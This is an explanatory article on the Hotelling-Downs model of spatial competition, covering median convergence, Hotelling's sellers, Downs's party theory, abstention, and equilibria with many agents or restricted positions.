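# The Hotelling-Downs model of spatial competition with several agents and restricted positions

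## What is the Hotelling-Downs model?

The Hotelling-Downs model is a mathematical model of competition in which rivals each pick a point on a line and every customer or voter goes to the nearest rival. The line can represent a street with shops along it, or political opinion from left to right with parties along it. The economist Harold Hotelling proposed the model in 1929, mainly with sellers in mind, and Anthony Downs used it at length in 1957 to study political competition (Osborne, 1995, *Spatial Models of Political Competition Under Plurality Rule*). In the best-known result, two rivals who may stand anywhere both choose the median, the point that splits the voters in half.

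### The rules

Voters sit at fixed points on the line. There may be only a few, or so many that it is easier to treat them as a continuous distribution. The agents, which may be shops, candidates or parties, know where the voters are and choose their positions simultaneously. Every voter then votes for the nearest agent. A voter halfway between two occupied positions counts as half a vote for each, and agents who share a position split its votes equally. An agent's total is its vote share. Each agent wants the largest share possible and does not care about the position itself.

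The voters make no strategic decisions, so only the agents are players in the game. Each voter has a favourite point and likes other positions less the further they are from it, equally in both directions, so the nearest agent is always the best one. Osborne calls such a voter "merely an automaton".

### Counting an agent's votes

Suppose an agent stands at $s$, with the nearest occupied position on the left at $l$ and the nearest on the right at $r$. Voters switch from one agent to the next at the midpoints, $a = (l+s)/2$ and $b = (s+r)/2$. Everyone between $a$ and $b$ votes for the agent at $s$. Write $F(a,b)$ for the number of voters from $a$ to $b$, ends included, and $F(a,a)$ for the number exactly at $a$. The vote share, in the form that Bhaskar and Pyne (2024) use in *Equilibrium Computation in the Hotelling-Downs Model of Spatial Competition*, is then

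$$u(s) = F(a,b) - \tfrac{1}{2}F(a,a) - \tfrac{1}{2}F(b,b).$$

The two subtractions assign half of the voters at each midpoint to the neighboring position. An agent with no one to its left gets every voter on that side, and likewise on the right. If several agents share the position $s$, they split $u(s)$ equally.

The formula depends only on $l$, $s$ and $r$, so an agent three places along can move without changing this agent's vote share, provided it does not land between $l$ and $r$. The distance from $a$ to $b$ is always $(r-l)/2$, wherever in the gap the agent stands, so an agent moving between two neighbours slides a window of fixed width over the voters. If the voters are evenly spread, the agent gains nothing by moving within the gap.

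Harrenstein, Lisowski and colleagues (2021), in *A Hotelling-Downs Framework for Party Nominees*, give a small example with nine voters on the points 0 to 4: one voter at 0, one at 1, two at 2, two at 3 and three at 4. One agent stands at 2 and two agents stand together at 4. The agent at 2 gets the four voters at 0, 1 and 2. The two voters at 3 are halfway between the occupied positions, so they add one vote to each side. That makes five votes for the agent at 2 and four for the pair at 4, or two each. (The voters at 3 are equally near to all three agents, but the split goes by position first and only then by agent.)

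### Best response and equilibrium

A best response is a choice that gives an agent the highest payoff available, given what the others have chosen. In the example, the best response for either agent at 4 is to move to 2. That agent would then share five votes with the agent already there and get 2.5 instead of 2, which is more than any other point on the line offers.

In a pure equilibrium, each agent chooses one position, without randomizing, and no agent can gain by moving alone. Each agent's position is therefore a best response to the others. Two agents might still gain by moving together, and the equilibrium need not be good for the voters.

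A median position has at least half the voters at or to its left and at least half at or to its right. Among the nine voters above, six are at 3 or to its left and five are at 3 or to its right, so 3 is a median, and it is the only one. The middle of the line, 2, is not a median because only four voters are at or to its left. The median depends on where the voters are, not on the length of the line.

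Now only two agents compete for these nine voters, and each agent chooses one of the five points. The table gives one agent's vote share for each combination of positions, and the rival gets the rest.

| Own position | Rival at 0 | Rival at 1 | Rival at 2 | Rival at 3 | Rival at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 4.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 7 | 4.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 6 |
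| 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Best response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The agents' positions are best responses to each other only when both are at 3. Suppose both agents start at 0 and take turns to move. The first moves to 1 and takes eight votes. The second moves to 2 and takes seven. The first then moves to 3 and takes five, and the second joins it there. Each now has 4.5 votes, and neither can get more by moving.

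A second way to reach the same answer requires less prediction by the agents. In every column, position 0 does worse than position 1 and position 4 does worse than position 3, so no sensible agent picks 0 or 4. With those gone, 1 does worse than 2 against every remaining choice, and with 1 gone, 2 does worse than 3. An agent can get to the median just by assuming that its rival avoids plainly bad positions and that the rival assumes the same about it. Harrenstein and colleagues note that this kind of elimination also finds the central point when there is one voter on each of an odd number of points.

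### Why two agents meet at the median

If voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and two agents stand at $x$ and $y$, with $x < y$, the left agent gets every voter up to the midpoint between them, a share of $(x+y)/2$, and the right agent gets the rest. The left agent's share grows as $x$ grows, so it gains by moving towards its rival, and the right agent likewise gains by moving left. No pair of separate positions can therefore be an equilibrium. For instance, agents at ¼ and ¾ each get half the votes, but if the left agent moves to ½, the midpoint shifts to ⅝ and its share rises to 62.5%.

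In the remaining cases, both agents stand at the same point $x$ and get half the votes each. If $x$ is below ½, more than half the voters are to the right, and an agent that moves slightly to the right gets nearly all of them. If $x$ is above ½, an agent gains in the same way by moving slightly to the left. At $x = ½$, neither agent gains by moving. An agent that moves to some $z$ below ½ gets $(z+½)/2$ of the votes, which is less than half, and moving right is no better. So the only pure equilibrium has both agents at ½.

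(A small oddity here is that most positions have no best response at all. Against a rival at 0.3, an agent wants to be just to the right of 0.3, as close as possible without touching, and there is no closest point. This does not damage the proof, which only needs somebody to have a better move.)

Let $V$ be the total number of voters, whose distribution is arbitrary. The argument starts, like Osborne's proof, from the observation that an agent can always tie by standing where its rival stands. So in an equilibrium neither agent has less than $V/2$. Their votes add up to $V$, so each has exactly $V/2$.

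Suppose one agent is at a position $y$ that is not a median. Then more than half of all voters lie strictly to one side of $y$, say the right. The other agent can move just to the right of $y$, close enough that more than half the voters are still to the right of the midpoint between the two agents, and so get more than $V/2$. It had exactly $V/2$ before, so it gains by moving, and the pair was not an equilibrium. Both agents must therefore be at medians in equilibrium.

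It remains to show that two agents at medians are in equilibrium. An agent at a median gets at least $V/2$ wherever its rival goes. If the rival is to its left, the agent keeps everyone at its own position and to the right, which is at least half, and the same argument applies if the rival is to its right. So if both agents are at medians, each gets exactly half, and neither can gain by moving because the other would still get at least half.

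Usually there is a single median, and both agents stand there in equilibrium. Harrenstein and colleagues show that the median need not be unique, using an example with one voter at 0, one at 4 and nobody between. They count only occupied positions as medians, which gives 0 and 4. Under the definition above, every point from 0 to 4 is a median, and any pair of those points is an equilibrium in which each agent gets one vote. So each agent stands at a median in equilibrium, but the two can be far apart if there are no voters in the middle of the line.

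In much of the literature, agents aim to win instead. They prefer winning to a tie and a tie to losing, and they don't care about the margin. With two agents the equilibrium is the same. Osborne (2025), in *Electoral competition*, proves this for any odd number of voters, and also shows that the median is then at least as good for an agent as any other position, whatever the rival does. This second result doesn't hold when agents maximize vote share. Against a rival at 0 in the table, an agent gets eight votes at position 1 and seven at the median. Either position wins, but an agent who maximizes vote share prefers 1.

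### What the proof takes for granted

Three of the model's assumptions do most of the work, and relaxing them changes the subject considerably.

The proof assumes there are only two agents, so either can secure half the votes by copying its rival's position. With three agents, copying no longer guarantees half the votes, and a pure equilibrium may not exist.

The model assumes that each agent can take any position. The proof uses this assumption when it moves an agent onto its rival's position or right beside it, but a real party may have no candidate there. Harrenstein and colleagues regard this as the more serious of the two restrictions, since parties "can only count on a few potential nominees", each tied to a fairly fixed political stance. Such an agent must choose from a set of positions, called its candidate list, which may not include the median.

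The model assumes a fixed set of agents, so nobody can enter or drop out. If entry were allowed, with voters spread evenly and both agents at ½, a newcomer just to the right of ½ would take almost half the votes and leave the original two with about a quarter each.

Other assumptions also matter, above all that everyone votes. In *Costly Voting in the Hotelling–Downs Model*, Wolf and Meir (2026) let voters stay home when the difference between two candidates is too small to make voting worthwhile. If voters and voting costs are both evenly spread, the candidates end up at ¼ and ¾. The median result assumes full turnout, so it does not apply to elections in general.

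### When finding an equilibrium becomes a computing problem

With two agents and a free line, finding the equilibrium means finding the median. With many agents and limited lists of positions, there may be no such shortcut, so it matters how long a computer would need to find an equilibrium. Twelve agents with ten positions each have a trillion possible combinations, and every further agent multiplies that by ten. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. If the time grows as the cube, for example, doubling the input multiplies it by eight, which is far more manageable than a tenfold increase for each new agent. Some problems have solutions that are quick to check but seem slow to find. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use the example of a Sudoku puzzle. A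 pure equilibrium is also quick to check, since testing one proposed combination for the twelve agents means trying each agent's nine alternatives, or 108 moves in all. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these quick-to-check problems. No known algorithm solves any of them in polynomial time in every case, though particular cases can be easy. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post, counts tens of thousands of equivalent problems, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, still open in December 2026, and most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. For the Hotelling-Downs model, Bhaskar and Pyne found a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where all agents choose from the same finite list, while Harrenstein and colleagues proved that the problem is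 NP-complete when each party has its own list.

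## How did a model of two sellers become a model of elections?

In the nineteenth century, Joseph Bertrand and Francis Edgeworth argued that two sellers of the same good could never settle on a price, since either could undercut the other slightly and take every customer. Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*, replied that a seller who charges slightly more loses only some customers. Others stay because they live nearer to the shop, like how its owner does business, or go to the same church. He used distance to represent all of these reasons.

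### Hotelling's two sellers

The market is a line of length $l$, which Hotelling said could be a town's main street or a transcontinental railroad. Buyers are evenly spaced along it, and each buys one unit whatever it costs. Seller A is at distance $a$ from the left end and seller B at distance $b$ from the right end. Production is free, but a buyer pays $c$ per unit of distance to carry the goods home, and so chooses the seller whose price plus transport cost is lower.

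If the sellers charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, the buyer who is indifferent between them stands $x$ to the right of A and $y$ to the left of B, where

$$p_1 + cx = p_2 + cy, \qquad a + x + y + b = l.$$

A sells $a+x$ units. Solving for $x$ and multiplying by the price gives A's profit:

$$\pi_1 = p_1\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(l+a-b) + \frac{p_2-p_1}{2c}\right].$$

Each seller picks the price that earns it the most, given the other's price. The two conditions hold together at

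$$p_1 = c\left(l + \frac{a-b}{3}\right), \qquad p_2 = c\left(l - \frac{a-b}{3}\right).$$

In Hotelling's example, the street is 35 units long and carriage costs 1 per unit of distance. Seller A is 4 units from one end, and seller B is 1 unit from the other. A charges 36 and sells 18 units of the good, for a profit of 648. B charges 34 and sells 17, for a profit of 578. Neither gains by changing its price a little, because only a few customers switch.

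Hotelling then fixed A's shop and asked where B would open. At the prices above, B's profit is $\frac{c}{2}\left(l + \frac{b-a}{3}\right)^2$, which grows with $b$, so B wants to be closer to A, on whichever side has more street. In the example, if B moves from 1 unit to 7 units from its end, the two profits swap, so that B earns 648 and A earns 578.

This is bad for customers. If the shops stood a quarter of the way in from each end, no customer would travel more than a quarter of the street, and the average trip would be an eighth. With both shops in the middle, the average trip is twice as long, which Hotelling counted as an argument for socialism.

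Hotelling thought rivals would be drawn together wherever they choose how similar to be. The line could measure the sourness of cider, with a customer's distaste for cider sweeter or sourer than they like replacing the cost of transport. "Methodist and Presbyterian churches are too much alike; cider is too homogeneous", the article ends. Just before that, he applied the idea to American parties. Republicans and Democrats, he wrote, make their platforms as alike as they can, and candidates dodge questions for fear of losing votes. His example was the Democrats, who had once opposed protective tariffs but were drifting towards the Republican position. They had no need to fear losing committed free-traders, who would still prefer them to the Republicans, and they could gain votes from people whose views lay between the two parties.

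That passage is about a page long and has no mathematics. As the textbook chapter *Anthony Downs and the Spatial Theory of Party Competition* points out, Hotelling did not put the parties on a line from left to right or mention a median voter. Later writers added both.

### The mistake about prices

Hotelling had considered only small price changes. Fifty years later, d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979) showed in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* that a large price cut can be profitable. If the street has length 1, transport costs 1 per unit of distance, and each shop is at distance $a$ from its own end, then by Hotelling's formula both sellers charge 1, and each serves half the street and earns ½. The shops are $1-2a$ apart, so a seller that cuts its price to just under $2a$ is cheaper, transport included, even for a customer at the rival's door. That seller takes the whole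 street and earns almost $2a$, which is more than ½ whenever $a$ is above ¼.

If both shops are closer to the middle than the quarter points, Hotelling's prices are not an equilibrium. With shops at 0.4 and 0.6, for example, a seller who charges just under 0.8 earns nearly 0.8 instead of 0.5. D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that no other pair of prices is an equilibrium either, unless the shops are on the same spot, in which case both sellers charge and earn nothing. Hotelling had noted in a footnote that his formula failed for some pairs of locations, but the prices he offered instead were not an equilibrium.

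Each seller gains by moving towards the centre while the shops are far apart. Once they are close, there are no equilibrium prices and hence no profits to compare, so the argument cannot show that the sellers will move all the way together. When the three economists made carriage cost grow with the square of distance, every pair of locations had equilibrium prices, but each seller then gained by moving away from the other. If the shops are placed symmetrically on the street of length 1, the equilibrium price equals the distance between them. Each seller serves half the street, so it earns ½ if the shops are at the two ends, ¼ if they are at the quarter points, and nothing if they meet.

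None of this affects the result about elections. Closeness hurts sellers because it sets off a price war, but parties do not compete on price. A party that moves next to its rival simply gains the voters in between, and the median proof does not use prices. Hotelling's conclusion therefore holds up better for parties, which he mentioned only in passing, than for the shops he analysed.

### Customers who drop out, and a committee that votes

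Hotelling assumed that buyers always buy, and he saw that this assumption mattered. If customers buy less when transport costs more, a seller that moves towards its rival loses sales to the customers it moves away from, so the two sellers may stop some distance apart. Arthur Smithies developed this case in a 1941 paper that Downs later used.

Suppose, for example, that prices are fixed, customers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and nobody travels more than ¼. Two sellers at ¼ and ¾ then serve everyone. If the left seller moves to ½, it serves only the customers between ¼ and ⅝, and its share falls from 50% to 37.5%. If customers would travel any distance, the same move would raise its share to 62.5%. With limited travel, the seller loses customers behind it twice as fast as it gains them in front, because the midpoint between the two sellers moves only half as far as the seller does.

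The median came into the theory through separate work by Duncan Black, a Scottish economist who in 1948 was studying committees that choose between motions by majority vote. His model had no sellers or parties. He assumed only that the motions can be put in an order and that each member has a favourite and, on each side of it, likes motions less the further away they are. Such preferences are called single-peaked. They require only an order, not distances, so a member whose favourite is 3 may prefer 5 to 2, although 2 is nearer.

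If every member has single-peaked preferences, the median member's favourite motion never loses a vote against another, for the same reason that an agent at the median never gets less than half the votes. Gehlbach's *Electoral Competition under Certainty* extends this result to two parties that care only about winning. They still meet at the median even if voters dislike a policy on one side of their favourite more than an equally distant policy on the other. The midpoint rule for counting votes fails for such voters, so calculating exact vote shares requires the stronger assumption that voters dislike equal distances equally in both directions.

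### What Downs added

Downs added an account of what parties want. *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs, 1957), an article drawn from his book of the same year, defines a party as a team of people who seek office for the income, prestige and power it brings. In this account, parties have no policy aims of their own and choose policies to win votes, much as a firm chooses products to make money. Policies that please the public are a by-product of seeking votes.

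Downs then borrowed Hotelling's line, marked it from 0 to 100 and made five assumptions. All voters agree on the order of the parties from left to right. Each voter has single-peaked preferences. The distribution of voters is fixed within a society, though it differs between societies. A party may move along the line as far as its nearest rival but not past it. When a party moves towards the centre, some voters at its end of the line may stay home because they no longer see much difference between the parties.

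Under this last assumption, the parties' positions start to depend on how voters are distributed. Downs had two parties start at 25 and 75. If most voters are near 50, both parties move there, since each gains more votes in the centre than it loses at its end. If voters are bunched near the two extremes, the parties move outwards instead. He thought this was dangerous for democracy because each change of government would reverse policy, and half the country would always find the result repugnant.

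Two peaks in the distribution of voters are not enough to keep two vote-seeking parties apart. With full turnout, the parties meet at the median even if few voters are there, because extremists still vote for the nearer party. The parties move apart only if extremists threaten to abstain. Yet Mellacher (2025), in *Recovering the Original Downs Model of Spatial Party Competition*, observes that what economists now call the Hotelling-Downs model usually leaves out both abstention and the ban on overtaking. He attributes this partly to the harder mathematics they require and partly to Downs, who played them down in his book.

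Downs justifies the ban by arguing that voters need parties to be consistent. Comparing parties on every issue takes more time than it is worth to most voters, since one vote almost never decides an election. So they judge a party by its ideology, meaning its general picture of a good society, and use that as a guide to its positions on specific issues. The guide is only useful if the party sticks to its ideology. A party can shift gradually, but if it suddenly moved to the other side of its rival, it would look unreliable and rational voters would stop supporting it.

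The restriction that parties cannot leap over one another mattered most to Downs when there were more than two parties. Hotelling saw no difficulty with a third seller, who would settle next to one of the first two. In Downs's retelling, the two outer sellers close in on the middle one until it has almost no customers and leaps to the outside. The same thing then happens to the new middle seller, without end. Downs argued that the cycle cannot start if parties cannot leap.

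Downs expected several parties where the electorate has several peaks, with one party on each. A party that moved left from its peak would gain voters on the left and lose as many on the right, so it would stay where it was and stress its differences from its neighbours. This argument works for a party with rivals on both sides if voters are equally dense around the midpoints between it and each rival, though such a party has no particular reason to be on its peak. If everyone votes, the outermost parties gain voters by moving inwards and lose none, so Downs again had to assume that extremists would stay home. Mellacher put Downs's assumptions into a computer simulation and found that stable outcomes with several parties were common, but that Downs was wrong about what produces them and exactly where the parties stand.

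The electoral rules also limit the number of parties. Under proportional representation, a party with a small share of the vote can win seats and join a coalition, so new parties form until there is no room left between the old ones. If only the party with the most votes wins, small parties merge until two are left. Voters with many parties choose between clearer programmes, but a coalition then governs with a mixture of them, so Downs did not think these voters necessarily had more say.

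### Stokes's objections

The political scientist Donald Stokes made the best-known early attack in *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963). He argued that most spatial accounts fit poorly with the evidence on how voters and political leaders behave, and that American parties do not compete along anything much like a single ideological line. He also distinguished issues on which people want different things, such as the level of a tariff, from valence issues, on which they all want the same thing, such as honest government or prosperity. There is only one position to take on a valence issue, so a party has to win votes by persuading voters that it will deliver.

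The first objection is more serious for the theory. Suppose two parties compete by proposing how to divide a fixed sum between three groups of equal size. An equal split loses to a plan that gives the first two groups half each. That plan loses to one that gives 60% to the first group and 40% to the third, which loses to one that splits everything between the second and third. Gehlbach shows that every division loses to some other, so the parties have no equilibrium. This can happen with only two dimensions, and choosing the median does not generally solve the problem.

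Later theorists have answered Stokes in two ways. Some found that parties competing in several dimensions should still stay within a fairly small region, often near the point that is the median on each dimension. Others conceded a good deal to Stokes and changed what the parties compete over. *Downs and Two-Party Convergence* (Grofman, 2004) describes work in which each party talks mainly about the issues on which voters already trust it, so the parties differ in emphasis and have no reason to converge.

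Valence fits into the model more easily, because it works like a difference in price. Grofman and Scott Feld modelled voters who give an incumbent the benefit of the doubt and switch only to a challenger who is clearly closer to them. Suppose voters are evenly spread from 0 to 1, the incumbent is at 0.3, and every voter treats the challenger as 0.1 further away than it is. A challenger at 0.35 gets no votes. A challenger at 0.5 gets everyone above 0.45, which is 55% of voters, and wins. The larger the incumbent's advantage, the further from the incumbent the challenger must be to win any votes.

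The one-dimensional model therefore remains as a special case. Grofman lists more than a dozen assumptions behind convergence and argues that dropping almost any one of them tends to move the parties apart. He sees Downs's theory as most useful as a list of reasons why real parties differ.

### When voters can stay home

Downs himself had dropped the assumption on that list about abstention, and Wolf and Meir now model abstention much more exactly. In their model, a voter's gain from voting is the distance to the further candidate minus the distance to the nearer one. Each voter also has a personal cost of voting, and votes only if the gain is at least as large as the cost. Voters do not discount the gain by the tiny chance that their vote will decide the result.

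In Downs's rule, extremists stay home when the parties become too alike. Under this rule, everyone is less likely to vote when the candidates are alike, but the voters between the candidates are the least likely to vote. A voter halfway between them gains nothing from one winning instead of the other and stays home, while a voter at the far end of the line gains the full distance between the two.

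In the paper's running example, positions and costs are both spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a voter who stands to gain 0.5 votes with probability one half. Let the candidates be at $c_1 < c_2$, with a gap of $\Delta = c_2 - c_1$. Everyone to the left of candidate 1 gains $\Delta$ by voting. Between candidate 1 and the midpoint, the gain falls steadily from $\Delta$ to zero. Candidate 1's votes, as a fraction of the whole electorate, are therefore

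$$u_1 = c_1\Delta + \frac{\Delta^2}{4}.$$

With candidates at 0.3 and 0.8, this gives 0.2125 for the first, and the matching formula gives 0.1625 for the second. The first candidate's best position to the left of its rival is where its distance from the left end, $c_1$, is half the gap between the candidates, $\Delta/2$. The second candidate's distance from the right end must also be $\Delta/2$. The three lengths add up to 1, so $\Delta = ½$ and the candidates are at ¼ and ¾. Each gets the votes of 3/16 of the electorate, so turnout is 3/8.

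If the left candidate now moves to ½, its votes fall from 0.188 to 0.141, but it wins because its rival's votes fall further, to 0.078. The result therefore depends on candidates' aims as well as on who votes. A candidate who wants as many votes as possible, perhaps because public funding depends on them, stays at ¼, while one who wants the largest margin of victory moves toward the median. These aims are equivalent only with full turnout. Wolf and Meir show that as candidates put more weight on the margin, their equilibrium positions move from the quarter points back to the median. If voters also turn out less when their own candidate is far from them, the candidates stay apart even when they care almost entirely about the margin, at least when voters are evenly spread.

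The assumption about how people vote matters just as much. In an earlier model by John Ledyard, voters do take into account the chance that their vote will be decisive. The two candidates converge, and since they are identical, nobody votes. Assuming that people vote as if they could decide the election is a simple way to explain why they vote at all, but it also helps to keep the candidates apart.

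The gap between the candidates depends on how strongly turnout responds when they move apart, and low turnout alone does not widen it. If many voters are close to indifferent about voting, a candidate who moves outwards brings many of them to the polls. If instead half of the electorate never votes, whatever the candidates do, and the rest behave as before, every vote total halves, no candidate's best position changes, and the candidates remain at ¼ and ¾ with turnout of 3/16. In one of the paper's examples, higher voting costs reduce turnout from 37.5% to 26.9%, yet the gap shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.42, because those who still vote are mostly people who would vote anyway.

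Downs's link between divided voters and divided parties also reappears in a more precise form. If costs are evenly spread, exactly half of the electorate lies between the candidates in every equilibrium. The candidates are therefore further apart when more voters are near the extremes, and closer together when most are near the centre. Even then they never take the same position, although Downs had thought they would.

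### Where sellers and parties differ

Teachers usually explain the model today with two ice-cream vendors on a beach, an example that does not appear in Hotelling's article. It suits the assumption of free movement because a vendor can push the cart anywhere on the beach, and customers do not care where it was the day before.

Gehlbach notes that the model assumes parties can commit to any position they announce, but Downs had already explained why voters distrust a party that moves too far or too fast. Party members also limit where a party can move. As *Anthony Downs and the Spatial Theory of Party Competition* explains, people who join a left-wing party tend to be to the left of the country, and if they elect the leader, candidates for that job must please them first. Primary elections have a similar effect. Grofman describes a model by Anthony McGann in which voters are evenly spread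 and belong to the party whose median member is nearer to them. The two party medians are then at ¼ and ¾, so a nominee who suits the members of either party is far from the centre.

In practice, a party often chooses between a few people whose views voters already know. Take the nine voters of the earlier example, whose median is at 3, and suppose one party has possible nominees only at 0 and 1 while its rival can choose any of the five points. If the rival chooses 3, the restricted party cannot match it to force a tie and gets at most three votes. But the rival does even better away from the median, because against a nominee at 1 it gets six votes at 3 and seven at 2. The parties end up at 1 and 2, and neither can do better by switching.

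## What happens when three or more candidates can stand anywhere on the line?

Limiting one party's nominees in the last example only moved the equilibrium, but adding a third agent eliminates it, even when all three can stand anywhere on the line and care only about how many votes they get.

### Why three agents never settle

Suppose voters are evenly spread from 0 to 1 and the agents start at ⅙, ½ and ⅚, with a third of the votes each. The left agent can move to 0.4 and win everyone up to 0.45. The right agent can then move to 0.6 and win everyone above 0.55. That leaves the middle agent with 10%, and it would get the same share anywhere between its rivals, because its share is always half the distance between them. So it jumps over the left agent to 0.39 and gets 39.5%. The agent at 0.4 is now in the middle with 10.5%, and it jumps too, say to 0.61, where it gets 39.5%.

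Downs's ban on leaping over a rival would stop this cycle, but here agents may stand anywhere. The cycle begins from one particular arrangement, but a short proof shows that no arrangement of three agents is an equilibrium. If the agents do not all share one position, at least one end of the row has a single agent. That agent gains by moving towards its nearest rival, since it keeps the voters behind it and picks up more in front. If all three share a position, each has a third of the votes. At least half the voters are on one side of them, and an agent can win nearly all of those by taking a small step to that side.

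The proof doesn't assume that voters are spread evenly, so three agents who maximize votes have no pure equilibrium under any continuous distribution without gaps. It does require continuity. If at least a third of the voters are exactly at the centre and the rest divide equally between left and right, all three agents can stay at the centre, because each gets a third of the votes there and would get at most a third by moving away.

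### Four agents or more

The same reasoning gives three conditions that any equilibrium with more agents must meet. Each end position must have at least two agents, because a lone agent there would gain votes by moving inwards. No position can have more than two. If three agents shared a position, each would get a third of its votes, but at least half of those votes would come from one side, and an agent could win nearly all of that half by moving slightly to that side. Where two agents share a position, they must draw equally from left and right, or one of them would gain by moving slightly towards the side with more votes.

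Another way to see why three agents have no equilibrium is that they cannot form a pair at each end. Four agents can, and they must form exactly two pairs. Let the left pair stand at $d$. With evenly spread voters, it gets a share $d$ of the vote from its left, so it must get $d$ from its right. The boundary between the pairs is then at $2d$, and the right pair is at $3d$. The right pair must also have equal shares on both sides, so it is $d$ from the right end. Therefore $4d = 1$, and the pairs are at ¼ and ¾.

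Each agent now has a quarter of the votes. If an agent at ¼ moves to a point between the pairs, it gets half the votes in the gap, which is still a quarter of the total. If it moves outside either pair, it gets less than a quarter, and if it joins the other pair, it gets a third of one half, or a sixth. No agent can therefore gain by moving.

Five agents need a pair near each end and one agent between them. If each pair is $d$ from its end of the line, balance puts the single agent $2d$ from each pair, so $6d = 1$. The pairs are then at ⅙ and ⅚, and the single agent is at ½. The single agent gets a third of the votes and everyone else gets a sixth. A paired agent would still get a sixth if it moved into a gap between a pair and the single agent, or if it joined the single agent at ½. The single agent would get at most a sixth outside the pairs. It could move a little to one side and keep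 its third, but this would unbalance the pair it moved towards, and one of that pair would move outwards.

With six agents, two stand alone in the middle, at $3d$ and $1-3d$. Balance at the pairs does not determine the gap between these two, which is $1-6d$ long. The gap cannot be negative, so $d$ is at most ⅙. If it were longer than $2d$, a paired agent would move into it and get more than $d$, so $d$ is at least ⅛. Every value of $d$ from ⅛ to ⅙ gives an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many.

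| Agents | Positions in pure equilibrium, voters evenly spread | Vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | both at ½ | ½ each |
| 3 | none | |
| 4 | two at ¼, two at ¾ | ¼ each |
| 5 | two at ⅙, one at ½, two at ⅚ | ⅙ for each paired agent, ⅓ for the single one |
| 6 | two at $d$, one at $3d$, one at $1-3d$, two at $1-d$, with $d$ from ⅛ to ⅙ | $d$ for each paired agent, $½-2d$ for each of the others |

*Hotelling-Downs with Facility Synergy* (Anshelevich, Lin and Prisament, 2026) notes that there are infinitely many equilibria whenever there are more than five agents.

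### The 1975 conditions and their correction

The economists Eaton and Lipsey gave the general treatment in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Reconsidered* (1975). For evenly spread voters, they gave two conditions that they considered necessary and sufficient for equilibrium. The agents at each end must be in pairs, and no agent's whole market may be smaller than another agent's market on one side.

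Bhaskar and Pyne report that these conditions are not sufficient. They cite a correction by Hayashi and Tsuge (2019), *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Equilibrium of the Hotelling Model*, which gives a counterexample with eight agents, in pairs at 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. The four outer agents get 0.1 each and the four inner ones get 0.15 each. The largest one-sided market is the stretch from 0.3 to 0.5, which two agents share, so each gets 0.1 from that side. No agent gets less than 0.1 in total, so the conditions hold. But an agent that moves from 0.3 to 0.5 gets 0.2 instead of 0.15, so this is not an equilibrium.

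The counterexample depends on how a pair's votes are divided between its two agents. Suppose one of the agents at 0.3 takes the pair's voters to the left and the other takes those to the right. The right-hand agent then has a one-sided market of 0.2, which is more than the 0.1 that an outer agent has in total, so the arrangement fails the 1975 conditions, as it should. If the pair instead splits its votes equally, the rule almost everyone uses now, the conditions need repair. Hayashi and Tsuge themselves complain that the original terms are unclear.

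Their replacement works for four or more agents. Let $d$ be the distance from the left end of the line to the first agent. The agents are in equilibrium exactly when

- two agents stand at distance $d$ from each end of the line,
- the gap between each of these pairs and the next agent is $2d$,
- no gap anywhere is longer than $2d$, and
- any two neighbouring gaps add up to at least $2d$, counting a gap of zero between agents who share a position.

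Each of the outer agents gets $d$ votes. An agent that moves into a gap gets half the gap's length, so the third condition means that no agent can get more than $d$ by moving into a gap. A single agent between two others gets half the sum of the gaps beside it, so the fourth condition means that no agent has less than $d$ before moving. In the eight-agent example, $d$ is 0.1 and the middle gap is 0.4, twice the limit of $2d = 0.2$.

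### When voters are not evenly spread

Eaton and Lipsey warned that results for evenly spread voters do not carry over to any other distribution. An agent between two rivals gets the same vote share anywhere in its gap only if the density of voters is constant. Otherwise it moves towards the denser side until voters are equally dense at both of its boundaries. This further condition for equilibrium leads to their best-known result, that if the density is nowhere flat, the number of agents cannot be more than twice the number of peaks in the distribution.

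The argument is roughly that every occupied position needs its own peak in voter density, and no position holds more than two agents. A single agent in its best spot has equal densities at its two boundaries. Normally the density is rising at the left boundary and falling at the right one, since otherwise shifting the interval between them slightly would capture more voters, so there is a peak between them. If two agents share a position, the density there must be at least as high as at either boundary, since otherwise one of them could gain voters by moving towards the denser boundary. So there is again a peak between the boundaries.

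An equilibrium can have at most two agents if the distribution of voters has one peak, and at most four if it has two. For example, suppose voters form two equal tent-shaped groups side by side, with peaks at ¼ and ¾ and almost nobody at ½. Placing two agents on each peak is an equilibrium, because an agent that moved to ½ would get an eighth of the votes instead of a quarter. Three agents have no equilibrium here, so staying within the limit is necessary but not sufficient.

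### Votes, margins and winning

So far every agent has maximized its votes. This is reasonable for shops, but Osborne argues in his 1995 survey that it is not reasonable for candidates, because maximizing votes can conflict with winning when there are three or more of them. Ronayne (2018), in *Extreme idealism and equilibrium in the Hotelling–Downs model of political competition*, gives a simple example with evenly spread voters. Candidates at 0, 0.5 and 0.8 get 25%, 40% and 35%, so the middle one wins. If it moves to 0.2, it still gets 40%, but the right-hand candidate now gets 50%. A candidate that only maximizes votes is indifferent between 0.5 and 0.2, even though it wins only at 0.5.

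One alternative is to maximize plurality, meaning a candidate's vote share minus that of its strongest rival:

$$M_i = v_i - \max_{j\neq i} v_j.$$

A winner then wants a bigger margin and a loser wants a smaller deficit. This is the same as maximizing votes when there are two candidates and everyone votes, but not when there are five, and the five-candidate equilibrium in the table disappears. A candidate at ⅙ has a sixth of the votes and trails the candidate at ½ by another sixth. Moving to ⅓ leaves the candidate's own share at a sixth, but takes votes from the leader and gives others to the candidate still at ⅙. Those two now have a quarter each, so the deficit halves to a twelfth.

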